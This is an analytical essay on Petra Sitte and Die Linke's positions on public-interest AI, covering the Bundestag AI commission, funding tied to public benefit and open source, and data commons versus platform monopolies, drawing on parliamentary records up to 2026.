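# Petra Sitte and Die Linke on public-interest AI, open source and data commons

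## Petra Sitte, Die Linke and the Bundestag's AI commission

Petra Sitte is a German politician of Die Linke, the party to the left of the Social Democrats (SPD). She sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2005 to 2025 and worked mainly on research and digital policy. From 2018 to 2020 she was a full member of the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence. In those years and afterwards, she and her party argued for AI that serves the common good and against treating AI as a contest between national economies.

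Public-interest AI is AI that people develop and use to benefit society at large. The usual German adjective is *gemeinwohlorientiert*, "oriented to the common good". The phrase alone does not distinguish the parties, which disagree about the conditions they attach to it. In December 2018 the Bundestag's research committee debated three opposition motions on AI, and both the Greens and the far-right AfD mentioned the good of society in the titles of their motions, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019) shows.

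Sitte and Die Linke argue that public money for AI should go to projects that benefit the public, and that the results should be open to all. They also argue that shared data infrastructure should replace the private data stores of a few platform companies, and that AI research should follow the rules of open science.

Some of these words have fixed meanings:

- Open source is software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. For AI models, people dispute whether this must include the training data.
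- Open data is data that anyone may use and pass on, with few or no conditions.
- A data commons is a pool of data that its participants hold and govern for shared use under common rules, and that no single company owns. It need not be open data: hospitals could pool patient records for research without letting everyone read them.
- Open science is the practice of making publications, research data, methods and software freely available.

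### Sitte's work in parliament

Sitte, born in Dresden in 1960, studied economics at the University of Halle-Wittenberg and took her doctorate there in 1987. She spent fifteen years in the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt before moving to the Bundestag, where she became a deputy chair of Die Linke's parliamentary group and sat on the committees for research and for digital affairs. Research was her main field. As late as November 2023 she apologised to the digital committee for misjudging its speaking rules, explaining that she came from the research committee, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023).

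Sitte and other members of her group also asked the government how lobbyists had influenced the research ministry's implementation of the national AI strategy of November 2018. The government replied in *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie*.

The research committee's debate of December 2018 is the best early record of the party's line on AI. Sitte was Die Linke's rapporteur, the member who reports on a matter for her group. The committee's report attributes each statement to a parliamentary group without naming the speaker, so the words may not be hers. Die Linke supported the Greens' focus on sustainability and the common good, arguing that companies were unlikely to provide it. It rejected the basic direction of the government's AI strategy. The group argued that every country with such a strategy wanted to lead and set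 much the same priorities, although most of the problems to solve were global, and that cooperation made more sense.

Unlike Die Linke, the liberal FDP wanted precise targets so that Germany would catch up with the USA and China, and the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) hoped for a leading role in AI development. The Greens took a middle position. In their text for the Deutscher Bundestag (2018), they ruled out a "blind race" with the USA or China but also warned that Germany might lose touch internationally. Die Linke voted for the Greens' motion and against those of the FDP and the AfD. The committee recommended that the Bundestag reject all three.

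### How a commission of inquiry works

A commission of inquiry (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body that studies a large subject and makes non-binding recommendations. According to a Bundestag brochure, the parliament's rules of procedure provide for such commissions to prepare decisions on extensive and important matters. The main difference from the standing committees is that outside experts sit on them on equal terms with members of parliament.

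Members who disagree with the majority can write a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*), which the commission prints in its report. This right is valuable to a small opposition party, which lacks the votes to change the majority's text but can have its own proposal printed alongside it.

Die Linke had already learned what it could achieve in such a body from the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on the internet and digital society, which ran from 2010 to 2013 and produced a report of about 2,000 pages. Halina Wawzyniak (2013), the party's lead member on the commission, wrote in *Ein Netz für alle* that Die Linke had raised the same questions in every project group (a working group on a single field): who owns the digital world, who has fair access to it and what it can do for democracy. She found most of the recommendations friendly to industry and attributed this to the majority's choice of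 experts. Die Linke's two experts, Annette Mühlberg of the trade union ver.di and Constanze Kurz of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, had no staff, while company representatives had sometimes brought several.

Wawzyniak made an exception for open access and open science, where she wrote that the commission's recommendations came very close to the positions of Die Linke. On net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all data alike, the opposition parties wanted a law and the governing coalition trusted the market, so the demand for a law survived only as a dissenting opinion. Strict data protection also remained a minority proposal. As a representative of Die Linke, Wawzyniak had reason to find some success for her party. Still, it is plausible that other parties could agree more easily to make knowledge freely available, much of it paid for by the state, than to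 impose rules on private companies.

Sitte wrote that the commission's recommendations were not laws, and that the government had ignored some of them while the commission was still working. She planned to use the report to remind future coalitions of what they had once recommended.

### The AI commission and Die Linke's seats in it

The Bundestag set up the AI commission on 28 June 2018. Die Linke was one of the four groups behind the decision, with the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the FDP. On the same day, Sören Bartol (2018), a deputy leader of the SPD group, wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* that German policy should aim for worldwide leadership in AI innovation, inseparable from European values. So the founding groups did not agree on the commission's purpose.

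Nineteen members of parliament and nineteen experts worked on the commission for two years. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who were both members, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. The report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700. It runs to about 800 pages and contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. A general part on questions that cut across all fields, such as access to data, discrimination, law and ethics, precedes the reports of the six project groups.

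Knowing who sat in which project group helps readers judge who wrote what. The table gives Die Linke's places as of 12 June 2020, from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

| Project group | Member for Die Linke | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economy | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 2. State | Anke Domscheit-Berg (chair) | Katharina Zweig |
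| 3. Health | Petra Sitte | Achim Kessler |
| 4. Work, education, research | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 5. Mobility | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Andreas Wagner |
| 6. Media | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig |

Butollo, a sociologist, and Zweig, a computer scientist, were the party's experts. The others were members of parliament.

Although Sitte was a research politician, she did not sit in the project groups on research or the economy. Tatti held Die Linke's place in both. Sitte's membership of the commission is therefore not evidence that she wrote a dissenting opinion on research or company funding, though such an opinion may well match what she said elsewhere. She did speak for Die Linke as a whole at the public presentation of the results on 28 September 2020, where she gave the group's summing-up, according to the programme, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt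 Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020). A month later she was among the members who handed the report to the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, as a photograph in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020) shows.

### The abstention

Die Linke abstained on the report, which all the other groups approved. Julia Hoffmann's article *Nicht besonders clever* (2020), in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, quotes the reason from Sitte's press release. Sitte wrote that the report lacked proposals for basing AI development on a different European idea of social and democratic values, and that it defined Europe's own development merely by competition with the USA and China. Her group thought it wrong to focus purely on *Standortlogik*, roughly the habit of judging policy by what it does for Germany as a place to do business.

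Die Linke had already said much the same in the research committee almost two years earlier, when the commission had barely begun.

It is harder to say whether the charge is fair. Bartol's talk of global leadership supports it, and so does the interim summary of the project group on the economy, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019). The group had discussed support for start-ups, test spaces for new ideas, ambitious flagship projects and data spaces for companies. A footnote gives the view that only AI for the common good deserves funding as the opinion of an unnamed minority.

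But "merely" goes too far. Hoffmann also quotes the commission's summary, in which it calls for democratic control of AI based on a shared understanding of a good and just life, including for future generations. Lothar Schröder, a former board member of ver.di who sat on the commission as an expert, compared the finished report with 21 of the union's demands. He found full agreement on fifteen, partial agreement on four and none on two, which were state-supported part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. The fifteen included demands that AI meet ethical, democratic and social standards and that everyone share in the profits from it. Schröder had helped write the report and relied on his own judgement, but this much agreement with a union's demands still shows that the report is about more than competition with China.

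Sitte's first sentence holds up better than her second. She complained of missing *proposals*, and a text can be full of values without containing a measure to put them into practice. Hoffmann, who had no party line to defend, similarly judged that none of the project groups managed to develop concrete measures. The commission could not agree, for instance, on the inspection body for algorithms that the SPD had requested to protect people from discrimination in decisions on credit or job applications. Hoffmann's judgement is too harsh, since the report has a long list of recommendations, though many of them are little more than calls for further research or debate.

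### How others received the report

The SPD presented the result as a success. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, René Röspel (2020), the SPD group's spokesman on AI, said that the added value of AI must be social. He credited his party with recommendations for more research on the labour market, a debate on the future of social insurance, stronger co-determination in companies and more research on how people work with machines. To calm the discussion, he also quoted the report's description of AI as simply the next stage of digitalisation. Sitte would hardly have objected to the list, but it covers the world of work and leaves open who owns the data and the software, the question Die Linke had brought to the internet commission ten years before.

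The industry association Bitkom (2020) was warmer still. Its president, Achim Berg, praised the report as a reference work of lasting value. He said Germany should give up the principle of collecting as little data as possible and aim to make data available for use, and that funding should move towards applications in business and public administration. He called separate regulation of AI a step in entirely the wrong direction. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, had sat on the commission as an expert on the CDU/CSU side. Bitkom's praise gives Sitte's complaint some support, because an association of technology companies saw little in the report to fear. But it does not prove the complaint, since Schröder was content as well.

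Die Linke abstained on the commission's report but later invoked its recommendations. In *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, a June 2023 motion on the EU's planned AI law, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) complained that the federal government was already using AI widely without applying the commission's recommendations for the public sector. Wawzyniak had planned to use the earlier report in the same way. The motion suggests that the abstention had more to do with the AI report's overall direction than with its individual recommendations.

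When the digital committee debated the motion that November, Sitte said that the government represented the European single market very well in the negotiations, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. The SPD and the Greens agreed with parts of the motion but would not vote for it. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU, who had chaired the AI commission's project group on the economy, said that Die Linke had only ever talked about the risks and drawbacks of AI. Her description is reasonable for the motion, which consists largely of bans, checks and labelling duties, but it does not fit what Die Linke's group had said in 2018, when it backed open data and asked for more cooperation between countries.

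## Public money for AI: public benefit and open source as conditions

In December 2019 the majority of the AI commission's project group on the economy wanted much more public money for AI, especially for start-ups, applied research, computing infrastructure and help for smaller companies. A minority wanted the state to fund only AI that serves the common good. Their view appears in one sentence in a footnote to the Bundestag's interim summary.

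The footnote gives no names, although another names the SPD and the Greens as the groups that did not see data protection as an obstacle. The sentence could have come from Die Linke's members, Tatti and Butollo, whose party had argued much the same in the research committee a year earlier. It could also have come from Lothar Schröder, who sat in the group for the SPD, or from one of the Greens.

### The majority's figures

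The project group compared planned AI spending in Germany and China, using figures from a study by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU. Germany planned to spend €3 billion by 2025. A Chinese city, spelled "Tijan" in the summary and presumably Tianjin, planned to spend €12.8 billion, and the Chinese company Alibaba up to €16 billion.

The figures are not quite comparable, since the footnote gives no period for the Chinese plans and Alibaba is a company. The group also noted that Germany planned to spend more than France or Britain. Still, the gap is striking, because a single city's budget is four times Germany's. But a government could spend €12.8 billion and still require every recipient to show a public benefit, so the spending comparison does not rebut the minority's position.

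The majority had a better argument. It hoped state funding would encourage small and medium-sized companies to invest more of their own money, and conditions that put companies off would defeat that purpose.

The majority accepted some steering of funding. It recommended that funding programmes take account of sustainable development, and it wanted ambitious projects with socially desirable aims. In the English summary of its final report (Bundestag, 2020), the commission wrote that AI applications should serve human well-being and dignity first and bring benefits to society. It also recommended promoting open data. The commission therefore broadly shared the minority's aim, but the minority wanted to deny funding to applicants who could not show a public benefit.

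### Who judges public benefit

Sitte would probably not have let ministry officials decide alone whether a project benefits the public, because she and her colleagues had asked how lobbyists influenced the research ministry's work on the AI strategy. A panel that includes patients, employees and independent researchers would be slower, but harder for one interest group to control.

The panel would need criteria. Wikimedia Deutschland (2023), the association that supports the German-language Wikipedia, published such criteria and showed how its own projects meet them. A project should be transparent, let people take part effectively, protect basic rights, avoid harm to the community and reduce inequality. It should also be openly accessible, and a community should manage and renew it together.

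Most of these criteria concern how people make and run something, and Wikipedia meets them almost by design. They are less useful for judging whether a project helps anyone. A company's cancer detector could save lives but fail the test of shared management, and a well-run participatory project could meet the criteria without being useful. *Yes, we are open*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute on digital society, offers a definition that is closer to a test of results. It defines technology for the common good as technology that creates collective benefit, supports social participation, respects basic rights and is ecologically sustainable.

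These aims can conflict, since a model that helps many patients may also use a lot of electricity. A funding body would therefore have to decide which criteria every project must meet and which merely improve an applicant's chances. Protection of basic rights should be required, but requiring shared management would exclude nearly every company. The funding body would also have to rely on forecasts, because nobody knows when a project applies whether its model will work. Paying the grant in stages, with a test before the last payment, would help.

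### What a funded project would have to open

A developer can publish three main parts of an AI model. The code contains the instructions for training and running the model. The weights are the numbers the model learns during training, and without them a user would have to retrain it from scratch. The training data are the examples it learns from.

Anyone with a model's code and weights can run and adapt it, but they often need to know the data as well to find out why it fails on certain cases. *Yes, we are open* therefore calls for openness at every stage, from data collection through training to use, because others cannot reproduce the results and society cannot exercise democratic control without it. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many useful projects whose data are private.

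Wikimedia Deutschland, which favours openness, warns in *Generative KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) that generative "open-source AI", meaning open models that produce text or images, increasingly looks illusory as an alternative to the few dominant suppliers. Its doubt concerns generative systems in public administration. A small open model for one medical task is more promising, since a university hospital and a company could train one without the resources of a platform company.

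Under the simplest rule, a firm publishes what the grant paid for and keeps the software it already owned, its brand, and any products and services it later builds with its own money. But companies usually have to pay part of the cost of publicly funded research themselves, and a company that has paid half will reasonably expect something in return.

### An illustration: a model for lung scans

In an invented example, a company applies for €4 million to train a model that marks suspicious spots on lung scans. The training scans would come from three university hospitals.

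| Funding rule | What the company must do | What the public gets | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Show technical merit and a market | A new product, jobs, tax revenue | Code, weights and licence income |
| Public benefit | Also show that the model helps patients | A model with a proven medical benefit, which hospitals pay to use | Code, weights and licence income |
| Public benefit and open results | Also publish code and weights | A model that anyone may use and improve | Its older software, its brand and income from services |

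The panel could draw on the commission's project group on health, of which Sitte was a member, for its test of benefit. In the Bundestag's report on its work, the group wrote that AI in health care should improve people's health and the quality of care and give staff more time for patients, rather than be an end in itself. The panel could check how many tumours doctors find with the model, how many false alarms it causes and how much time it saves.

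If the grant requires only a public benefit, the public pays twice, first through the grant and then through the hospitals' licence fees. If it also requires open results, the licence fees disappear but other costs remain. Software that helps with a diagnosis is a medical device under EU law, so a hospital cannot just download the weights and use them on patients. Somebody has to get the product approved, install it and watch for errors. The company that trained the model is well placed to sell this work, though it would probably face competitors.

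The scans cannot go online because they are patient data. A sensible rule would require the company to describe them, for instance by scanner type and patients' age and sex, so that others can look for gaps in the data. Researchers could apply for controlled access.

### Would firms stay away, and would rivals benefit?

Some firms would certainly stay away. A start-up whose investors expect it to own its technology would have good reason to refuse the grant. How much this matters depends on whether others, such as universities or companies that earn their money from services, can do the same work. The state could also pay the full cost of open projects and a smaller share where the company keeps the results. That would weaken the principle but preserve some of the private investment that the majority wanted.

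Rivals would also use the results free of charge. This is a serious drawback for the majority, which wanted European AI to be able to compete with the USA and China. It is less serious for Die Linke, which had asked for cooperation between countries. A clinic in Warsaw can use a German-funded model without preventing a clinic in Leipzig from using it too.

But the companies best able to profit from free models are those that already have the most computing power and customers, which gives a left-wing party its own reason to worry. *From Software to society* (2025), a report on the future of openness, describes openness as a mainstream success but warns that market consolidation is concentrating power. It recommends tying openness to social aims such as the common good. A licence can do part of this by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to publish it on the same terms. However,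 a company that only offers the model as an online service does not distribute it, so the licence must cover that case explicitly.

Neither objection defeats the funding rule, but both show that "open source" is too vague a condition for a grant. The grant terms must specify which parts have to be open, the licence and the share of the cost.

### How Die Linke voted on open source

Die Linke could vote on open source twice in 2024. In May, the digital committee considered an AfD motion for open-source software in public administration. The AfD wanted to reduce dependence on near-monopolies and give authorities the staff to evaluate the software. According to the Bundestag's report, Die Linke voted against the motion, as did the SPD, CDU/CSU, Greens and FDP.

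The aim was close to Die Linke's own, but the vote is weak evidence of the groups' views on open source, because the other groups routinely reject AfD motions. They had also all rejected an AfD plan for a central AI campus in 2021, according to the Bundestag's report on it.

A CDU/CSU motion on AI as a key technology is a slightly better test. The CDU/CSU wanted better conditions for start-ups and open source, and simpler access to computing hardware. It also wanted the state to act as an anchor customer, an early buyer whose orders help a young supplier to grow. Sitte was Die Linke's rapporteur, according to the Bundestag's transcript of the 15 May hearing (2024). The Bundestag's record of the committee vote in June shows that Die Linke voted against the motion, along with the governing parties and the BSW, a party that had split from Die Linke. Die Linke may still have supported some of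 the proposals while rejecting the motion as a whole.

The Berlin branch of the SPD, another party on the left, had made a similar but more specific demand in May 2024. In SPD Berlin's *Gemeingut KI* (2024), a party conference asked the SPD's ministers and members of parliament to promote open-source AI models as a commons. It wanted schools, authorities and smaller companies to be able to use the models, adapt them and examine them for bias.

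Die Linke's 2023 motion on the EU's AI law dealt with safety. Sitte and colleagues wanted to classify foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks, as high-risk systems, which an authority would check before they came onto the market. The CDU/CSU replied that the risk depends on the use, and the FDP warned that nobody could then develop such models in Europe. The FDP exaggerated, but the demand could seriously burden open models, because a large company can pay for lawyers and get through a long approval procedure more easily than a university team that gives its model away. Open source does not appear in the committee's account of the motion.

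The party also regularly questioned the government about its use of AI. By January 2022 the answers had shown more than 80 applications in the federal government. That count does not show how many of them the state may inspect, change or pass on. In a further question, published with the government's reply (Bundestag 2023), Die Linke complained that the government was ignoring the AI commission's recommendations. It repeated this complaint in its June 2023 motion.

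### The motion of March 2026

Sitte had left the Bundestag by the time Die Linke tabled its next major motion on AI. In *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) asked the government to limit further construction of AI data centres where possible, citing the environmental costs and what they called a speculative bubble. They also opposed the government's plan to support an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, with €800 million.

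The motion does not demand open-source AI or propose tying grants to public benefit. It does include parts of the older case, demanding that providers of all AI applications disclose their training data and that the government list its own applications and their risk assessments in a public register. In the explanatory section, Lemke and colleagues write that the administration should avoid any dependence on external providers, but they do not say how. One way would be for the state to run open-source software itself.

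A motion about risks would not normally include a funding programme, so the omission does not prove that the party has given up on open source. The opposition to new computing capacity is a bigger problem for the public-interest case, because public developers need computing power too. In *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl*, Butollo and Görnemann call for broad access to computing power and open-source AI. Lemke and colleagues could have asked the government to reserve time in the gigafactory for universities and open projects, but they rejected the subsidy.

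They justified this by arguing that no real profits, productivity gains or demand support the expansion. The argument about demand is weak, because even a bubble in share prices would not mean that nobody wants to use the technology. Their environmental argument is stronger, and one version of public-interest AI needs less power. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Offenheit neu verhandeln*, for example, recommends recognising open knowledge and smaller models as drivers of innovation, and basing public digital infrastructure on open standards and free open-source software.

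On 10 June 2026 the digital committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The CDU/CSU, AfD and SPD voted against it, and the Greens and Die Linke voted for it. The committee's report, published by the Bundestag as *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), gives the groups' reasons. The AfD said the motion would slow competition, innovation and efficiency. The SPD thought a government bill fulfilled the motion's main aims. The CDU/CSU thanked the government for supporting the "AI omnibus", an EU proposal to loosen parts of the AI law, which Die Linke wanted to stop. The Greens thought the motion focused heavily on risks but agreed the risks were real. None of these four groups commented on the gigafactory in the report.

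Die Linke abstained on an earlier Greens motion to give the Federal Network Agency enough staff to supervise AI, according to the Bundestag's report on that motion, even though Die Linke's own motion contained a similar demand.

### The Greens' plan and the government's experts

Three weeks later the Greens proposed a much bigger plan. In *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues (2026) asked for at least €100 billion for AI and the digital technologies and infrastructure it needs. The money would come through a competitiveness fund in the next EU budget, so the sum is not directly comparable with the €800 million in German support for the gigafactory.

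The Greens also wanted the state to become an anchor customer for trustworthy European and open-source AI. Public buyers would insist on open standards and avoid depending on single suppliers, and smaller companies would receive vouchers for European open-source AI. Lenhard and colleagues justified the urgency by citing US export controls of June 2026 that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. This is a good argument for open weights in particular, because a foreign government cannot withdraw a model that a public authority already runs on its own servers.

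Buying open-source AI is easier than funding it under a public-benefit test. An authority that needs translation software knows what it wants and can compare offers, whereas a funding panel has to predict what society will gain. But purchases mainly help suppliers that already have something to sell. The Greens proposed that companies receiving grants to introduce AI should train their employees and involve them early. They did not require recipients to publish their results, and they wanted industrial data to remain under European control. The minority's sentence of 2019 and the open-results rule therefore both go further on grants than the Greens' proposal.

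The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs had meanwhile set up an expert commission on competition and AI, the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz. Its final report is *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026). The commission recommended that every ministry include AI in its spending, that medium-sized companies, start-ups, research institutes and universities have easy access to AI infrastructure, and that funding be quick and simple.

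The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with a panel that examines each project's contribution to society, because people can argue for months about whether a model serves the common good. An open-source condition fits the recommendation better, since an official can check in an afternoon whether the company has published the code and weights under the agreed licence.

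## Shared data infrastructure in place of platform monopolies

A company that publishes its code and weights gives others a finished model, but they also need data to train a better one. A few platform companies hold much of the data people produce online, so the case for open software leads to the question of who controls data.

### Why platforms tend towards monopoly

Every driver who uses a navigation app sends the operator positions and speeds, which show where traffic is slow. The app then finds better routes, so more drivers install it and supply more data. A new competitor with a thousand drivers misses most traffic jams, even if it has better programmers.

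According to the extracts that Schröder and Röspel (2020) compiled from the AI commission's final report, companies with little data find it increasingly difficult, or even impossible, to challenge a rival that has a lot, because they cannot access its data.

This loop has limits. Once the app covers every major road, another million drivers add little, and drivers can use two apps. The loop also isn't the only explanation for the size of these companies. The Weizenbaum-Institut's booklet on platform power, *Plattformmacht*, also discusses unfair competitive practices and the low taxes that platform companies pay.

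In their June 2025 paper *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl*, Butollo and Görnemann argue that usage data are neither plentiful nor specific enough to train a general-purpose language model. Companies therefore collect as much recorded knowledge as they can, often disregarding copyright. They also need huge computing centres and highly qualified staff. Platforms have an added advantage in distribution because they can build AI into operating systems, office software and social networks that people already use.

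The examples of OpenAI and Anthropic support this correction. Neither had a search engine or a social network when it started, so neither could rely on the data loop. But OpenAI works with Microsoft, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, which suggests that computing power is harder to do without than user data. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Freies Wissen*, a position paper from 2025, cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Free data would not cover that cost, but shared data help more with specialised models, such as those that predict machine failures, for which computing is fairly cheap and good examples are scarce.

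### The commission's instruments

The commission's project group on the economy considered five ways to widen access to data. According to the Bundestag summary of December 2019, the majority recommended data pools, data spaces and changes to competition law. The group also discussed data trustees and a duty on public contractors to hand over data, but did not recommend them. The table shows how each of the five would typically work.

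| Instrument | Who holds the data | Who may use them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pool or cooperative | The members together | The members | The members, by vote or contract |
| Data trustee | The trustee, or the suppliers under its supervision | Applicants who meet the conditions | The trustee, under rules agreed with the suppliers |
| Data space | Each participant keeps its own | Participants who reach an agreement with the holder | Each holder, within common technical rules |
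| Competition law | The dominant company | Customers or rivals with a legal claim | Parliament, the competition authority and the courts |
| Duty on public contractors | The contractor and the public authority | Anyone, if the authority publishes the data | The authority, when it awards the contract |

Data pools suit companies that have the same problem but too little data on it individually. Ten makers of packaging machines might each have a few hundred records of breakdowns, too few to train a model, but together they would have thousands. The project group considered such pools essential for bringing AI into smaller companies and suggested cooperatives across different fields. Competitors who exchange data may break competition law, however, and the commission's final report found that this legal uncertainty keeps companies from sharing.

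A data trustee is a neutral body that manages access to data on behalf of the people or companies it comes from. Its neutrality depends on how it earns money. In a statement for the Bundestag, Blankertz pointed to the German rules for services that manage users' consent online. The state recognises such a service only if it has no economic interest of its own in the consent or the data. The same rule would make sense for trustees, though it makes them harder to finance, because charging for each access gives a trustee an economic interest in granting it.

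Participants in a data space keep their data where they are and agree on formats, proof of identity and standard contracts, so that one computer can find and request what another holds. The project group wanted more support for two existing initiatives, the International Data Spaces and the national research data infrastructure, but had not yet reached a verdict on Gaia-X, a European cloud and data project. Its caution was justified. In another statement for the Bundestag, Lange-Bever reported that measurable progress in building the infrastructure had been slow up to 2022, and partly blamed funding policy and the number of ministries and EU departments sharing responsibility. Even a working data space does little against a monopoly, because a platform can decline to take part.

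Competition law can apply even to companies that do not want to share their data. The project group wanted businesses to have more practical control over their own data and dominant platforms to have clear rules of conduct. A shop that sells through a large marketplace, for example, could then take its sales history to another one. Butollo and Görnemann think the EU's Digital Markets Act has made a start on this but should go further. People outside the left also demand access. The *Abschlussbericht* of the Expertenkommission „Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz“ includes non-discriminatory access to data and computing power among its levers.

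### A private bus operator

The duty to hand over data would apply to companies with public contracts if they provide essential public services or have privileged access to data. Suppose a city pays a private company to run its buses. The vehicles record their positions and delays, and sensors at the doors count passengers. Without a data clause, the operator in practice owns all of this data. When the contract ends after eight years, only the operator knows which stops are busy at which hour. Its competitors will bid cautiously or not at all, leaving the city with a small monopoly in a service it pays for.

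Under a data clause, the operator gives the city positions, delays and passenger counts in an open format, and the city publishes them. Competitors can work out how many buses and drivers they would need. A university can train a model that predicts crowding, and a passenger association can check whether the operator keeps to the timetable. In a statement for the Bundestag, Verhulst describes this kind of reuse, in which data collected for one purpose help explain or anticipate something else.

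The operator will add the cost of delivering the data to its bid, so the city will pay for it. The operator may also object that passenger counts are a business secret, though this objection is weak where the public finances the service. Privacy is a real problem. If only one person regularly takes the last bus to a village, the count shows when that person comes home. The city would have to hide small numbers, which makes the data less useful for planning rural lines, where planners have the least information.

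The clause also does not apply to map services and ride-hailing companies that have no contract with the city. These companies may know far more about how people travel, and they can also download the bus data.

### What Die Linke asked for

Die Linke supported open data in the research committee in 2018, but its later motions on AI hardly deal with shared data. The 2023 motion by Sitte and colleagues, which Domscheit-Berg also signed, does not ask for data pools, data trustees or a duty to share data. Its closest provision would give people affected by an automated decision the right to see the personal data behind it. The 2026 motion would make providers disclose what data they trained on, but not give others access to it.

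Neither motion uses the term "data commons", though it describes the idea well. These texts do not show that Sitte or Domscheit-Berg wanted more on shared data than the commission did. The group's dissenting opinions of 2020 may have gone further.

### Publicly run language models

Among people close to the party's work on the commission, Butollo makes the fullest argument for shared infrastructure, in a 2025 paper with Görnemann. They wrote it as researchers, and it does not bind the party.

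Butollo and Görnemann regard data as a social product because people create it by working and dealing with one another, while the companies that collect it keep the profit. They attribute the pace of the AI race to the companies' fear of losing their position, since falling behind in models could also lose them customers elsewhere. As a result, a few companies in the USA and China decide what knowledge goes into the models and how the models treat contested topics. Europe lags, and most of the Global South is shut out. Butollo and Görnemann also predict that the best models will become more expensive, leaving poorer users with weaker ones.

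Besides broad access to data and computing power, Butollo and Görnemann recommend open technology funds that give open-source AI projects computing time as well as money. They also call for language models that are *öffentlich-rechtlich*, the legal form of Germany's public broadcasters. A licence fee pays for the broadcasters and councils drawn from social groups supervise them, which is meant to keep the government at a distance. A public language model would need similar protection, because a government that controlled it could influence what millions of people read. Butollo and Görnemann do not say who would supervise such a model.

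Their recommendations fit their diagnosis better than a data pool alone would. If computing power and distribution matter as much as data, the state also has to provide computing power, and schools and authorities have to use the resulting systems. These requirements also make the plan expensive.

### Can generative AI be a commons?

Wikimedia Deutschland doubts that public ownership would solve the problem. Ideally, people in a commons are equals who decide for themselves what to contribute, and everyone benefits. Developers of large generative models instead take material from the web, sometimes against the express wishes of its authors, and give back nothing that a community could develop further. Authors and website operators defend themselves with good reason, but this may entrench the companies that already have the data. Large models also need so much money, staff and computing power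 that only very rich organisations can build them. Even if a developer published everything, hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training.

For these reasons the association also warns against large models run by the state as a public service. It expects them to have the same lack of openness and the same side effects of production. The point about openness is not convincing, since a public operator could publish its code, its weights and a full account of its data. The other objections are harder to answer, because a state-run model would still use a lot of electricity and its developers would still need other people's texts.

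The association's own alternative is Wikidata, a free database in which tens of thousands of volunteers have recorded more than 118 million items since 2012. Users can look up which of Germany's largest cities have a female mayor, check the sources and correct mistakes. Wikidata is a full data commons and shows that the idea works for facts, but it replaces only some uses of language models because it cannot draft a letter or summarise a report.

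### Who gains most from open data

Large companies such as Google can also use an open data commons and combine it with their private data, while a start-up has only the public data. Google trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, on extensive public data. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, Google then restricted access to the code and weights for commercial reasons and partly reopened it after public pressure. Programs that collect training data also overload the servers of open websites, and the people who maintain those sites pay the resulting costs.

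The obvious remedy, a licence requiring anyone who builds on the data to share the result, may not bind AI companies. Such licences rest on copyright, and the companies argue that the legal exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of works, already allows them to train. If they are right, they can ignore the licence's terms. According to the association, the same companies claim legal protection for their finished models because of their investment in them.

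Controlled access works better. A pool can admit only members who contribute data themselves, and a trustee can charge large companies more than universities. Both reduce openness somewhat, but the current situation is hardly a reason to leave things as they are. Plattform Privatheit, a research network funded by the federal government, notes that "sharing" today mostly means that large companies have exclusive use of their users' data.

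### Personal data

Pooling data also makes it easier to identify people, because combining two datasets that are harmless on their own can reveal a name. The AI commission wanted to keep the balance between privacy and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It also suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should be a crime.

The regulation does not cover anonymous data, but this exemption is of limited use. *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), the digital policy association D64's response to a consultation by the federal data protection commissioner, quotes the premise that developers usually cannot reliably anonymise the large amounts of data used for training. An open collection of web texts would therefore almost certainly contain personal data.

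The EU is moving towards wider use of data, and the Europäische Kommission's *Strategie für eine Datenunion* (2025) treats large amounts of high-quality data as a condition of competitiveness. In their 2026 motion, Lemke and colleagues oppose new exceptions for AI in data protection law. They argue that so much information about people is online, often without their knowledge, that letting companies train on it without consent would amount to giving up the protection of personal data. This position limits the contents of a public data commons as much as it limits private companies' use of data.

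### From opting out to prior consent

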